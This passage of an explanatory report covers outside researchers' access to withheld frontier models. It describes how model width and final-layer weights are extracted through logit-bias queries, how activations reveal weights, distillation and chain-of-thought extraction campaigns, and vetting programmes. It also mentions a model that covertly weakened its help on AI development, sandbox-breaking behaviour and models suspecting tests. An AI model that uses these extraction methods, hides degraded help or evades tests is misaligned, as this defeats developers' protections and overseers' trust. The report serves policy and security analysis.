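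Model size is a harder problem. The 2026 pilot used one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 40 billion weights at two bytes each. A model with a trillion weights would need at least 25 H100s just to store them. The enclave would then have to cover many connected machines, and the 2024 pilot's organisers warned that the timing of messages between processors could reveal details of the model.

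People's time is a bigger constraint than computing. Trask and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, and Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still require everyone to be online at once. If each new version of an experiment took half an hour of joint review, as in 2024, a researcher who revised her code 20 times would use ten hours of the developer's time. Joint review is manageable for a fixed set of questions but poorly suited to exploratory work on activations.

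None of these pilots involved a withheld model, and NDIF does not host closed ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider it technically feasible for companies to adopt their system while keeping the weights secret, and Garçon shows that Anthropic had already built remote inspection for its own staff. The US standards agency NIST plans to run evaluations with OpenMined's software and use the results to help develop voluntary standards. Trask and colleagues write that many evaluators already receive direct access to weights for work such as probing, but the evaluators in their example are the developer's own employees.

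## What a model's answers give away about it

A model computes its answers from its weights, so an outsider without access to the weights can still learn something about them from the answers. How much depends mainly on what else the developer returns with the text.

### Working out a model's width

The last step in a language model is a multiplication. By then the model has reduced the prompt to a list of numbers, its final activations a, and the length of that list is the model's hidden width. It multiplies the list by a block of weights W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The results are the logits, one score per token:

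z = W·a

Take a toy model with six possible tokens and a hidden width of two. Its six rows of weights are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, −1), (2, 1) and (0, 2). Three prompts might produce these scores:

| Prompt | Final activations (hidden from the user) | Scores for the six tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 2, 7, 2 |
| B | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, −1, 4, 4 |
| C | (2, −1) | 2, −1, 1, 3, 3, −2 |

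An outsider who sees only the scores can notice that each score for C equals A's score minus B's. The scores for any further prompt will also be some mixture of A's and B's, because the model computes all six scores from only two numbers. She needs two lists of scores to build all the others, so the hidden width is two. In a real model, she would collect lists until any new one could be built from those she already had.

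The scores also give her most of the last layer. Lists A and B, side by side, form a block of six rows and two columns that can do the same job as W. It isn't W itself, because for any invertible block G,

W·a = (W·G)·(G⁻¹·a)

so many combinations of weights and activations produce identical scores. She cannot tell from the scores alone which one the model uses.

### What researchers recovered from commercial models

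Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tried this on five OpenAI models with the company's permission. The interfaces returned log probabilities for only the top few tokens. But they also let users add a bias to any token's score, a feature meant to encourage or discourage particular words. The researchers could use this bias to push other tokens into the top few, work out their scores, and reconstruct the full list.

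| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were right and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers extracted the whole layer only from the two oldest models and then deleted the data. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently found the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). They estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, using less than $1,000 in queries.

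An attacker with these results is still far from having the whole model. The width gives some indication of the total size, which developers often keep secret, but the last layer is a small part of the model. In LLaMA 65B, an open model on which Carlini and colleagues tested their method, the last layer has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or about 0.4% of the total. They saw no obvious way to recover the layer beneath it, because the layers contain nonlinear operations that this kind of algebra cannot undo.

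OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues list several defences. A developer can remove the bias feature, replace it with a list of forbidden tokens, or refuse requests that use bias and log probabilities together, since the attack costs ten times as much without that combination. It can also limit the number of queries or add noise to the scores. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) showed on open models that hiding the log probabilities does not close the leak completely if token biases remain available.

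Many developers still return some scores. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models expose the 20 highest scores for each token. In a simulation of such an interface, simple classifiers trained on as few as 100 examples could recover information that a developer might expect to stay hidden.

Some of these defences would hinder vetted researchers much more than others. Someone who wants output probabilities rarely needs to bias arbitrary tokens, so she loses little if the developer removes that feature. A limit of 10,000 queries a day would hardly affect her either, whereas finding the width of the gpt-3.5 models took up to 40 million queries, which would take about 11 years at that rate. Noise, however, would corrupt the quantity she is trying to measure.

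That protection disappears if the developer gives the researcher full logits, which she needs for Anthropic's method of amplifying the differences between two versions of a model. If the model's hidden width were 8,192, she could work that out from slightly more than 8,192 queries. The developer has to accept that disclosure or compute the amplified logits itself. Finlayson and colleagues point out that the same property of the logits lets outsiders detect certain kinds of update, so the researcher could also check whether the developer had changed the model partway through her test.

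### Why activations can reveal weights

If the outsider in the toy example could also see the final activations, she could work out W exactly. For the fifth token, prompts A and B give her two equations:

3w₁ + w₂ = 7

w₁ + 2w₂ = 4

The only solution is w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, which is the fifth row of the block. Solving for the other five rows in the same way removes the uncertainty about G.

The same reasoning applies to any linear layer, which only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. If the layer takes n inputs, n independent examples of what goes in and what comes out determine all its weights. For a block of 8,192 × 8,192 weights, the 10,000 prompts in the earlier probe example would be enough, provided the server returned the activations on both sides of the block. Rounding would leave small errors, which she could reduce with more examples.

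A rule that lets researchers see activations but not weights doesn't fully separate the two. In many models, the first activations for a token are a row of weights from a lookup table, so returning them reveals those weights. Most layers between the first and last combine several linear blocks with nonlinear steps. An outsider who sees only such a layer's inputs and outputs can't get its weights by solving a few equations, but could train a substitute layer to imitate it.

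A developer can use this to decide which activations to return. Probing and steering usually need one point in each layer, so the developer can return that point and withhold the values on either side of a linear block. Researchers who trace a computation step by step would lose more, because they often need the values on both sides. Limiting how much data is returned also helps, although a single long document can supply more than 8,192 tokens of examples.

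### How much data the answers could carry

Suppose a withheld model has a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, so the file is 1 terabyte. Vetted users together receive 100 million output tokens from it. If the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens, each one can carry at most log₂(200,000) ≈ 17.6 bits, and the most that the text can carry is

100,000,000 × 17.6 bits ≈ 1.76 billion bits ≈ 220 megabytes

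These figures are an illustration and do not describe any particular model. If the developer returns more than text, the limit rises quickly:

| What users receive with 100 million tokens | Most it can carry | Compared with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 220 MB | 0.02% |
| Text and the top 20 scores for each token | 8.6 GB | 0.9% |
| One layer's activations (8,192 values, two bytes each) | 1.6 TB | 164% |

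Full scores would be even larger, at 40 terabytes, but mostly repetition. As in the toy example, the final activations and one fixed block of weights determine every score, so the scores for a new token add no more information than one layer's activations.

These figures are upper bounds. The text could carry 220 megabytes of weights only if something inside the developer's system, such as an intruder's program, were encoding them in the answers. Normal answers reveal far less, because the model generates them to fit the prompt. Even in the worst case, this much text could not hold a complete copy of the weights.

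For activations, the bound no longer rules out a complete copy. Genuine activations totalling 1.6 terabytes would not necessarily contain the model, because one layer's activations depend only on the layers up to that point. Working backwards through all the nonlinear steps would also be extremely hard. But a developer who returned activations could not rely on the volume of data for protection, and would have to control what the data contained.

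None of these limits helps against distillation. A hundred million tokens is roughly 75 million English words, or about 750 long novels, which is a lot of text for training another model.

### Training a copy on the answers

In distillation, the copier sends prompts to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves its answers. The copier then trains another model, the student, to predict those answers token by token, minimizing the same error as in ordinary training. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The student doesn't need to resemble the teacher internally, so the copier doesn't need to know the teacher's weights or hidden width.

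Output probabilities make each token more useful to her, because the student can learn to match the whole list instead of a single word:

L = −Σᵢ qᵢ log pᵢ

Here qᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i, and pᵢ is the student's. The copier then needs fewer samples, as an evaluator does.

The raw chain of thought is even more valuable to a copier. If the teacher model answers a hard mathematics problem with just "408", the student model learns almost nothing about how to solve it. Training on 2,000 tokens of reasoning as well can teach the student which method to try first, how to carry it out and how to notice a mistake. Much of that will help with other problems.

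Such skills may also carry over to dangerous subjects. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own research, a distilled model could help people gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects, and that the original model's safeguards did not carry over. Anthropic gives no details of the experiments there, so the size of the effect is unclear. If the finding holds, restricting vetted users to harmless topics would not make a withheld model's answers safe to leak.

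Developers therefore often show customers only a summary of the reasoning. Copiers have worked hard to get the full version. One laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract its reasoning. Most failed, but according to Anthropic the laboratory then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. A vetted evaluator with access to the raw chain of thought receives the material these copiers were after, with the developer's permission.

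A model's answers can help someone copy it even when its reasoning is hidden. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI wrote to a committee of the US Congress in February 2026 that Chinese firms had moved beyond extracting chains of thought. They were also using models to generate artificial training data, clean it and teach the student (the model being trained) which answers to prefer. Even a grade of a few tokens from the teacher (the model being copied) is useful, because it shows which of the student's own attempts was better.

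### The campaigns reported in 2026

On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of copying Claude. According to Anthropic, they had generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and all three had concentrated on coding, tool use and agentic work, in which the model carries out a long task by itself. Anthropic said DeepSeek had also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers against a set of criteria.

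Anthropic's September report gave much larger numbers and named seven Chinese firms:

| Firm | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million from May to July |
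| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

The seventh firm, SenseTime, had bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. An earlier letter from Anthropic to two senators had put Alibaba's total at 28.8 million, but that figure covered a different period, from 22 April to 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

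The accused firms said little. None of the first three had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (Liu, 2026) noted that DeepSeek had not commented on similar allegations from OpenAI either. In June, Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called distillation a widely adopted technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back China's progress. In July, China rejected the US government's claims and insisted that its AI industry had advanced independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot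 AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

Anthropic has an interest here, since it used the February report to argue for export controls it already supported. It based its attributions on internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other companies, but the report included no request logs for outsiders to check. But in September, three US agencies made similar accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six named firms of taking billions of tokens from several American developers' models since at least late 2024.

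The evidence is weaker for the claim that Moonshot built its Kimi K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Fable. A White House official made the accusation in July, and *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers objected to the lack of evidence. Moonshot had not responded when NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* appeared. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) counted 15 days between the public release of Fable and the preview of K3, which would leave little time for large-scale copying. The US agencies repeated the claim in September, but that month Anthropic said Moonshot's traffic went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older and weaker line of models.

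### How a vetted evaluator compares

An evaluator who asks a model 200 questions ten times each uses 2,000 exchanges. DeepSeek's campaign in the February report was at least 75 times as large, and the three campaigns together were 8,000 times as large. At its peak, Alibaba generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 2,000 a minute.

An evaluator running long agentic tests receives more from a model than the number of exchanges suggests. AISI's ten attempts with Claude Mythos Preview on one simulated network could use up to a billion tokens in total. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total 300 million. This comparison is rough, because Anthropic did not publish the length of DeepSeek's exchanges, and AISI's budget probably included text the model read as well as text it wrote. But transcripts of a model planning an attack, using tools and writing code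 would show the abilities that the copiers wanted.

One reason to think that a small, logged group of users adds little exposure is that Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public cannot use. However, Anthropic can report only the attempts it noticed, and copiers may have preferred easier targets. Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber abilities and moved to Opus 4.6 and another company's model because it considered their safeguards weaker.

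Logging protects against distillation less than it seems to. Anthropic recognises distillation by its huge volume of repetitive prompts aimed at a narrow range of abilities. Someone who used a vetted account to collect a few thousand excellent transcripts for training a copy would look much like an evaluator. Anthropic also lists security research programmes, educational accounts and start-up schemes among the routes that people most commonly exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

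Copiers appear to value a better model's answers more. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's copying campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A withheld model's answers would also be scarce, and those an evaluator collects would often include raw reasoning and responses from a version without safeguards, neither of which ordinary customers can buy.

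How much more useful a withheld model's answers are to a copier depends on what the public can already use. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards, a copier interested in ordinary subjects would gain little by using Mythos instead of Fable. A copier would gain more from a model with no public counterpart, such as Mythos Preview in April. Even then, a rival may get part of the way to matching the withheld model by copying public ones. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Anthropic argued in its letter to the senators that Alibaba's campaign would help Chinese companies reach "Mythos Preview-level" cyber capabilities sooner.

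Vetted users can also add up to a large total even if each one uses the model lightly. If 300 researchers each used 2,000 exchanges, their total of 600,000 would be four times DeepSeek's in the February report. To collect it all, a copier would have to get into many separate organisations, through stolen credentials or otherwise. The ordinary answers that one evaluator collects therefore add little exposure, but a large archive of raw reasoning from agentic tests could be worth stealing by itself. Developers can reduce this risk by limiting how much raw reasoning each project may keep, and for how long, without restricting what researchers can read during a test.

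Some defences against distillation, the training of a copy on a model's answers, would also damage research. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers so that the copies turn out worse. An evaluator who sends thousands of similar prompts about one dangerous ability could easily trigger such a defence. Unless the developer exempted her account, the model would seem less capable than it is, and she would have no way of knowing why.

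## How organisations are admitted, limited and monitored

A developer can exempt a researcher from its defences only if it knows who she is and trusts her to keep her account secure. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026, relies on this kind of trust. It gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in important software.

### The first members

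Anthropic itself chose the members of Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven outside organisations joined at the launch, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could scan their own code and open-source code, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

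In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most members, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. Anthropic therefore chose organisations for the damage an attack on them could do, not for their skill at studying AI models, although it said it would give priority to "safety testers" in a later expansion.

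By June, members had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. In October, Anthropic said they had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities from April to July, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500. More than 33,000 of the flaws were rated high or critical.

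These totals are rough because they came from 33 reports and organisations sorted their findings differently, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

How much the restricted model added depends on how many of these flaws a public model would have missed. A security firm's test of Mythos 5.2, a later version, offers limited evidence. One in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found had escaped every other leading model the firm tested. Anthropic did not name the firm, and some of the other models may also have been restricted.

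### One organisation's application

In October 2026, Anthropic merged Glasswing with the Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams looser safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. Organisations can apply to join the combined programme, which has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming suspected flaws. Red Team Access adds penetration testing, which means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. Specialized Access extends this to systems such as power grids and interbank payments, and Glasswing's members move into this tier.

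Suppose a water company wants its red team, the employees who test its security by attacking its systems, to use Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules as they stood in December 2026. An administrator verifies her identity and gives the company's legal name, address and registration number. She supplies the company's listing in an official register for the water industry and evidence that it runs a security programme, such as a current certificate or the security section of its annual report. She also names the team's leader, confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance, and shows that the team is competent, for example with a redacted report of an earlier test.

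The company must also require staff to use a login method that a fake website cannot capture and to work on company-controlled devices. It must restrict outgoing network traffic and run background checks. Help Net Security writes that applicants provide proof of these controls, but in its instructions Anthropic asks the organisation to "attest" to them. An attestation is the applicant's word, which is weaker evidence than an inspection.

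Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. Applicants that qualify for Defense Access get it while they wait. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days, which leaves little time for more than checking documents.

Some applicants fail for reasons they cannot easily change. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers whether someone could divert the capabilities to other uses or compel the applicant to hand over access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It and the US government jointly review every new applicant for Specialized Access.

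Once Anthropic approves an organisation, its administrator creates a separate workspace and adds only members of the team named in the application. Red Team Access allows 75 people per organisation and Specialized Access allows 25, while Defense Access has no default cap. If an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until it removes someone. The caps limit exposure, since each person with access is another possible source of a leak. If all of the roughly 200 Glasswing members filled 25 places, about 5,000 people would have the least restricted version.

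The water company may use the model only on its own systems. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate approval. This is usually for a managed service, in which the firm's staff operate the model and clients see only finished reports or repaired code. Every tier prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and damage to physical equipment. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

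### Recording misuse without blocking it

During the limited release of Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored partners for misuse but did not block the requests its monitors flagged, because a defender who wants to confirm that a flaw is dangerous may have to write the same attack code as a criminal. A filter that checks only the text cannot tell them apart, so vetting is used to establish who is asking. However, monitors detect misuse only after the model has answered, and an attack may be over before anyone reads the alert.

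The newer programme combines monitoring with blocks that loosen from tier to tier. Anthropic tested this by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated cyber operations five times each at every tier.

| Access | Trials the filters blocked | Trials the model completed |
|---|---|---|
| No membership | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

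With no safeguards, the model's success rate was 67.6%, almost the same as the 68% under Red Team Access. On these tasks, the filters gave no protection against a Red Team member, so Anthropic was relying on its choice of members and its monitoring. Some blocks remain in that tier, for example on deploying ransomware. Under Defense Access, the filters still let four complete operations through. The test covered only ten scenarios and did not measure how well the filters would stop someone who disguised an attack as defensive work.

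To monitor how Mythos is used, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for 30 days by default, and people review the alerts that its software raises. For companies that refuse to leave such sensitive data with a supplier, Anthropic is testing a system that runs the automated checks on records stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Eligible customers who already had an exemption from data retention can keep it for Mythos 5.2 until that system is ready, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic would have no stored conversations to search if it later suspected one of those accounts.

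### Fable and Mythos

Fable and Mythos are the public and restricted-access forms of one model. Fable has strict filters for cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos lacks some of them. The split began in June 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US export-control order made both temporarily unavailable, and Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations with the government's approval. Version 5.1 followed in September and 5.2 in November.

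When Fable 5.2's filters classify a request as dangerous, a weaker model answers instead. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 takes over for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. The filters catch penetration testing, writing attack code and most biology research. In early use, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the newer model's safeguards are just as robust, but the company's statement is the only support for this.

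Outside the filtered subjects, the two forms should behave almost identically. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. Safety researchers studying how the model flatters users or hides its mistakes can therefore learn most of what they need from Fable, without vetting. They do have to check which model answered each prompt, or they may mistake Opus's behaviour for Fable's.

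Anthropic also offers Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code, reports flaws and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. Companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Claude Security without joining the verification programme, but the product limits what they can ask the restricted model to do.

### OpenAI's Daybreak and Google's Argon

OpenAI opened its programme to far more people from the start. In April 2026 it was expanding Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). They got a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests. In August, days after delaying GPT-6 Astra over its hacking abilities, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber and expanded Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives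 cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

Daybreak has two tiers. Blue is for defensive work and accepts individuals, who have to verify their identity and log in with a physical security key. Red is for authorised attacks and accepts only organisations. Approved users still have to switch Daybreak on. Otherwise, on newer models, their requests get the standard safeguards. This reduces exposure slightly, because employees doing ordinary work do not use the model with loosened safeguards.

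OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra to the public but restricts its cyber functions. In mid-November, only Red customers could get fewer refusals from it. By the end of the month, OpenAI also allowed this for Blue users in organisations with Red approval. Other Blue users still get the standard safeguards. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red for each request, and the specialised model GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval. OpenAI checks the organisation's security set-up before granting that access and accepts requests only from network addresses it has listed.

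Google began Gemini 4 Argon with a narrower group, the selected cybersecurity workers whom Xataka described.

| Programme | Who chooses | Who qualifies | What members may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Anthropic | Security teams, infrastructure operators and individual researchers | Analyse malware, respond to attacks, confirm flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Anthropic | Testing firms and in-house red teams | Carry out authorised attacks |
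| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Anthropic, with the US government | Organisations that test critical systems | Carry out authorised attacks on those systems |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | OpenAI | Verified individuals, companies and governments | Do defensive work, with fewer refusals on some models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | OpenAI | Approved organisations | Carry out authorised attacks, with fewer refusals on Astra |
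| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI | Daybreak Red organisations with a further approval | Use the specialised model for the same work |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon at launch | Google | Selected cybersecurity workers | Use the model before the public |

### Where safety researchers stand

These programmes are poorly suited to researchers who want to study the withheld model itself. Anthropic's tiers loosen only the cyber filters, so they don't help someone studying biological misuse. They also prohibit any request with stated malicious intent, although writing such requests is a common way to test refusals. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that the user owns or has permission to test, which would not normally include OpenAI's own models.

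The evidence that applicants must supply is another obstacle. A university group that studies deception in language models may have no penetration testers or certified security programme. If admitted, it would receive answers with less filtering, but the programmes do not promise the output probabilities, activations or fine-tuning that many of its experiments need.

Developers' programmes for safety research mainly make public models cheaper to use. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) describes free credits for people working on AI safety and alignment. In a 2025 version of the page, Anthropic said it could not give access to non-public or experimental models through the programme because of the number of applicants. Even the safety researchers in Anthropic's fellowship, whom it funds and mentors, work mainly with open models and public interfaces.

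According to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, some safety researchers used Claude from 2022, before the company sold it to anyone. Access was more generous then in at least that respect, though selected outsiders still test new models before release. The UK's AISI (which did not get to test Mythos 5.1), METR and a group called Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. That model's outputs expressed suspicion of a test more often than those of any other recent Claude model, which makes research on its internals more valuable. But testers are invited, and researchers cannot simply apply to join them.

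Safety researchers can also run into restrictions meant for competitors. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, the model was designed to give less effective help with developing advanced language models, without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, called the restriction "appalling", and AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic also objected. The company apologised within days and made the restriction visible. A small share of all traffic can still be a large share of one laboratory's work, and a researcher unaware of the restriction could have reported the weakened answers as the model's real ability.

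When training version 5.2, Anthropic kept skills that could speed up AI development, such as designing better language models, at roughly the level of Opus 5.5. Because this limit was built into the model itself, a vetted user could not get round it by moving from Fable to Mythos.

### Safe harbour and independent selection

Outside researchers had asked for better terms well before these programmes began. *External Researcher Access to Closed Foundation Models*, a 2024 review for the Mozilla Foundation, found that the access developers gave them was inadequate. The same year, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, the developer promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises not to suspend their accounts for such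 work.

The second promise matters more for a withheld model. A researcher who loses access to a public model can sometimes continue on another account or through another supplier, but one who loses vetted access has no other way to use the model. If her tests look like misuse, an automated alert could end the project. She may also worry about losing access if her findings embarrass the developer, even if the developer would never revoke it for that reason. A safe harbour would help with both problems, but it would not get anyone admitted.

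Longpre and colleagues therefore also suggested that developers let independent organisations choose researchers. The 2021 proposal for a neutral board had the same purpose, as did Bucknall and Trager's idea of an independent panel for each project. For security work, Anthropic has accepted part of this argument. It wrote in April that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be the best home for software-defence projects like Glasswing. It did not offer to let such a body decide who may study its models.

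Developers have a reasonable case for choosing users themselves. They would suffer the loss if someone stole or copied the model. They learn what it can do before anyone else, and they hold the logs of each account's behaviour. They can cut off a suspicious user in minutes, while a board might take weeks to meet. An outside body that judged only the merit of research proposals could easily admit a laboratory with excellent research but poor security.

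These arguments support giving developers control over security, but they support letting them choose the research less strongly. A developer could publish the protections it requires and check that each applicant meets them, and an independent panel could then choose projects from the applicants that pass. The developer could still suspend an account in an emergency, but would have to justify the suspension to the panel afterwards. This would add little exposure compared with the developer admitting the same number of people itself, and researchers would have less reason to soften their conclusions. The developer would still set the number of places, so it could keep the group very small.

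## Risks from the staff, accounts and suppliers of vetted organisations

When a developer approves an organisation, its employees get access, and sometimes so do contractors and suppliers whom the developer has never checked. Outsiders can also gain access through the developer's own suppliers. On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reported that a handful of people in a private online forum were using Claude Mythos Preview without permission. They had gained access two weeks earlier, on the day Anthropic announced the limited release, and had used the model regularly since. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documents it had seen.

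Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays more of Bloomberg's account. One member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic. Hackers had taken information about Anthropic's past practices from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models, and this information helped the group guess where to find the model. The group had reportedly not used Mythos Preview for cyberattacks.

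Anthropic confirmed only part of this. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one vendor's environment and had so far found no breach beyond that environment. Anthropic uses such vendors to develop its models, so stricter vetting of Project Glasswing's members would probably not have kept the group out. A developer with suppliers would run much the same risk even if it gave no outside researchers access.

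David Lindner, the security chief of a software company, told Fortune that thousands of people probably had access through the approved companies, and that each additional person made a leak more likely. He also concluded that China must already have gained access. The reports contain no evidence that it had.

### RUSI's framework

The most detailed list of these threats is in a 2026 paper by Hurel and colleagues, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, including evaluators, security specialists and staff of AI companies. Participants and other specialists then reviewed drafts. Google, which has an interest in how much access developers are expected to give, supported the project, but the paper does not necessarily represent Google's views.

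Hurel and colleagues leave out open-weight models and access by regulators and law enforcement, and largely set aside harm from a model's own misbehaviour. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* separates access for governments, independent evaluators and cybersecurity defenders, and the framework was written for the evaluators. Most Glasswing members are defenders, but thieves can steal their logins in the same way.

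The framework has seven categories of risk:

- Model theft: someone obtains a working copy, by taking the weights or by distillation.
- Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about the training methods to build a similar model.
- Model manipulation: someone alters the model, for example by corrupting its training data.
- Safety bypass: someone gets round the safeguards.
- Accidental exposure: a mistake reveals sensitive material.
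- Credential compromise: someone steals or misuses a login.
- Access persistence: an account stays open after the work has ended.

Hurel and colleagues treat real-world attacks using the model as a possible result of the others.

Most of the real cases used to illustrate these categories did not involve evaluators. In 2025, thieves stole login tokens from an AI chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, and used the tokens to take their customer data. The same year, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centres. These cases show that suppliers and insiders can be dangerous, but not how often evaluators are. The LLaMA leak is the only example in which a developer gave a model to approved outside researchers, and in that case Meta had sent them the weights.

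The paper's Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each threat. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access, not that it is likely to happen. The matrix rates query access "high" for safety bypass and, because of distillation, "medium" for model theft. It rates reading a model's internals "high" for theft and accidental exposure. Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change the internals the riskiest kind of access.

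These ratings are too coarse to determine what access a researcher should get. The matrix puts reading activations and reading weights in the same row, though a server can return a few activations without exposing the weights. It also groups fine-tuning with direct changes to the safety controls. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and want them refined using real incidents.

### The chance of at least one compromised account

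Let p be the chance that an organisation has a compromised account in a given year, and n the number of organisations. If the organisations' risks are independent, the chance of at least one compromise is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Nobody has published a reliable value of p for vetted users, so the table tries two.

| Organisations | If p = 0.1% | If p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% |
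| 200 | 18% | 87% |

Fifty organisations that each have a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year carry about the same total risk as five with a 1% chance. A developer can therefore admit more organisations without raising the total risk, if it can make each one more secure. At 1% each, a programme the size of Glasswing, with about 200 members, would have about two compromised organisations a year on average.

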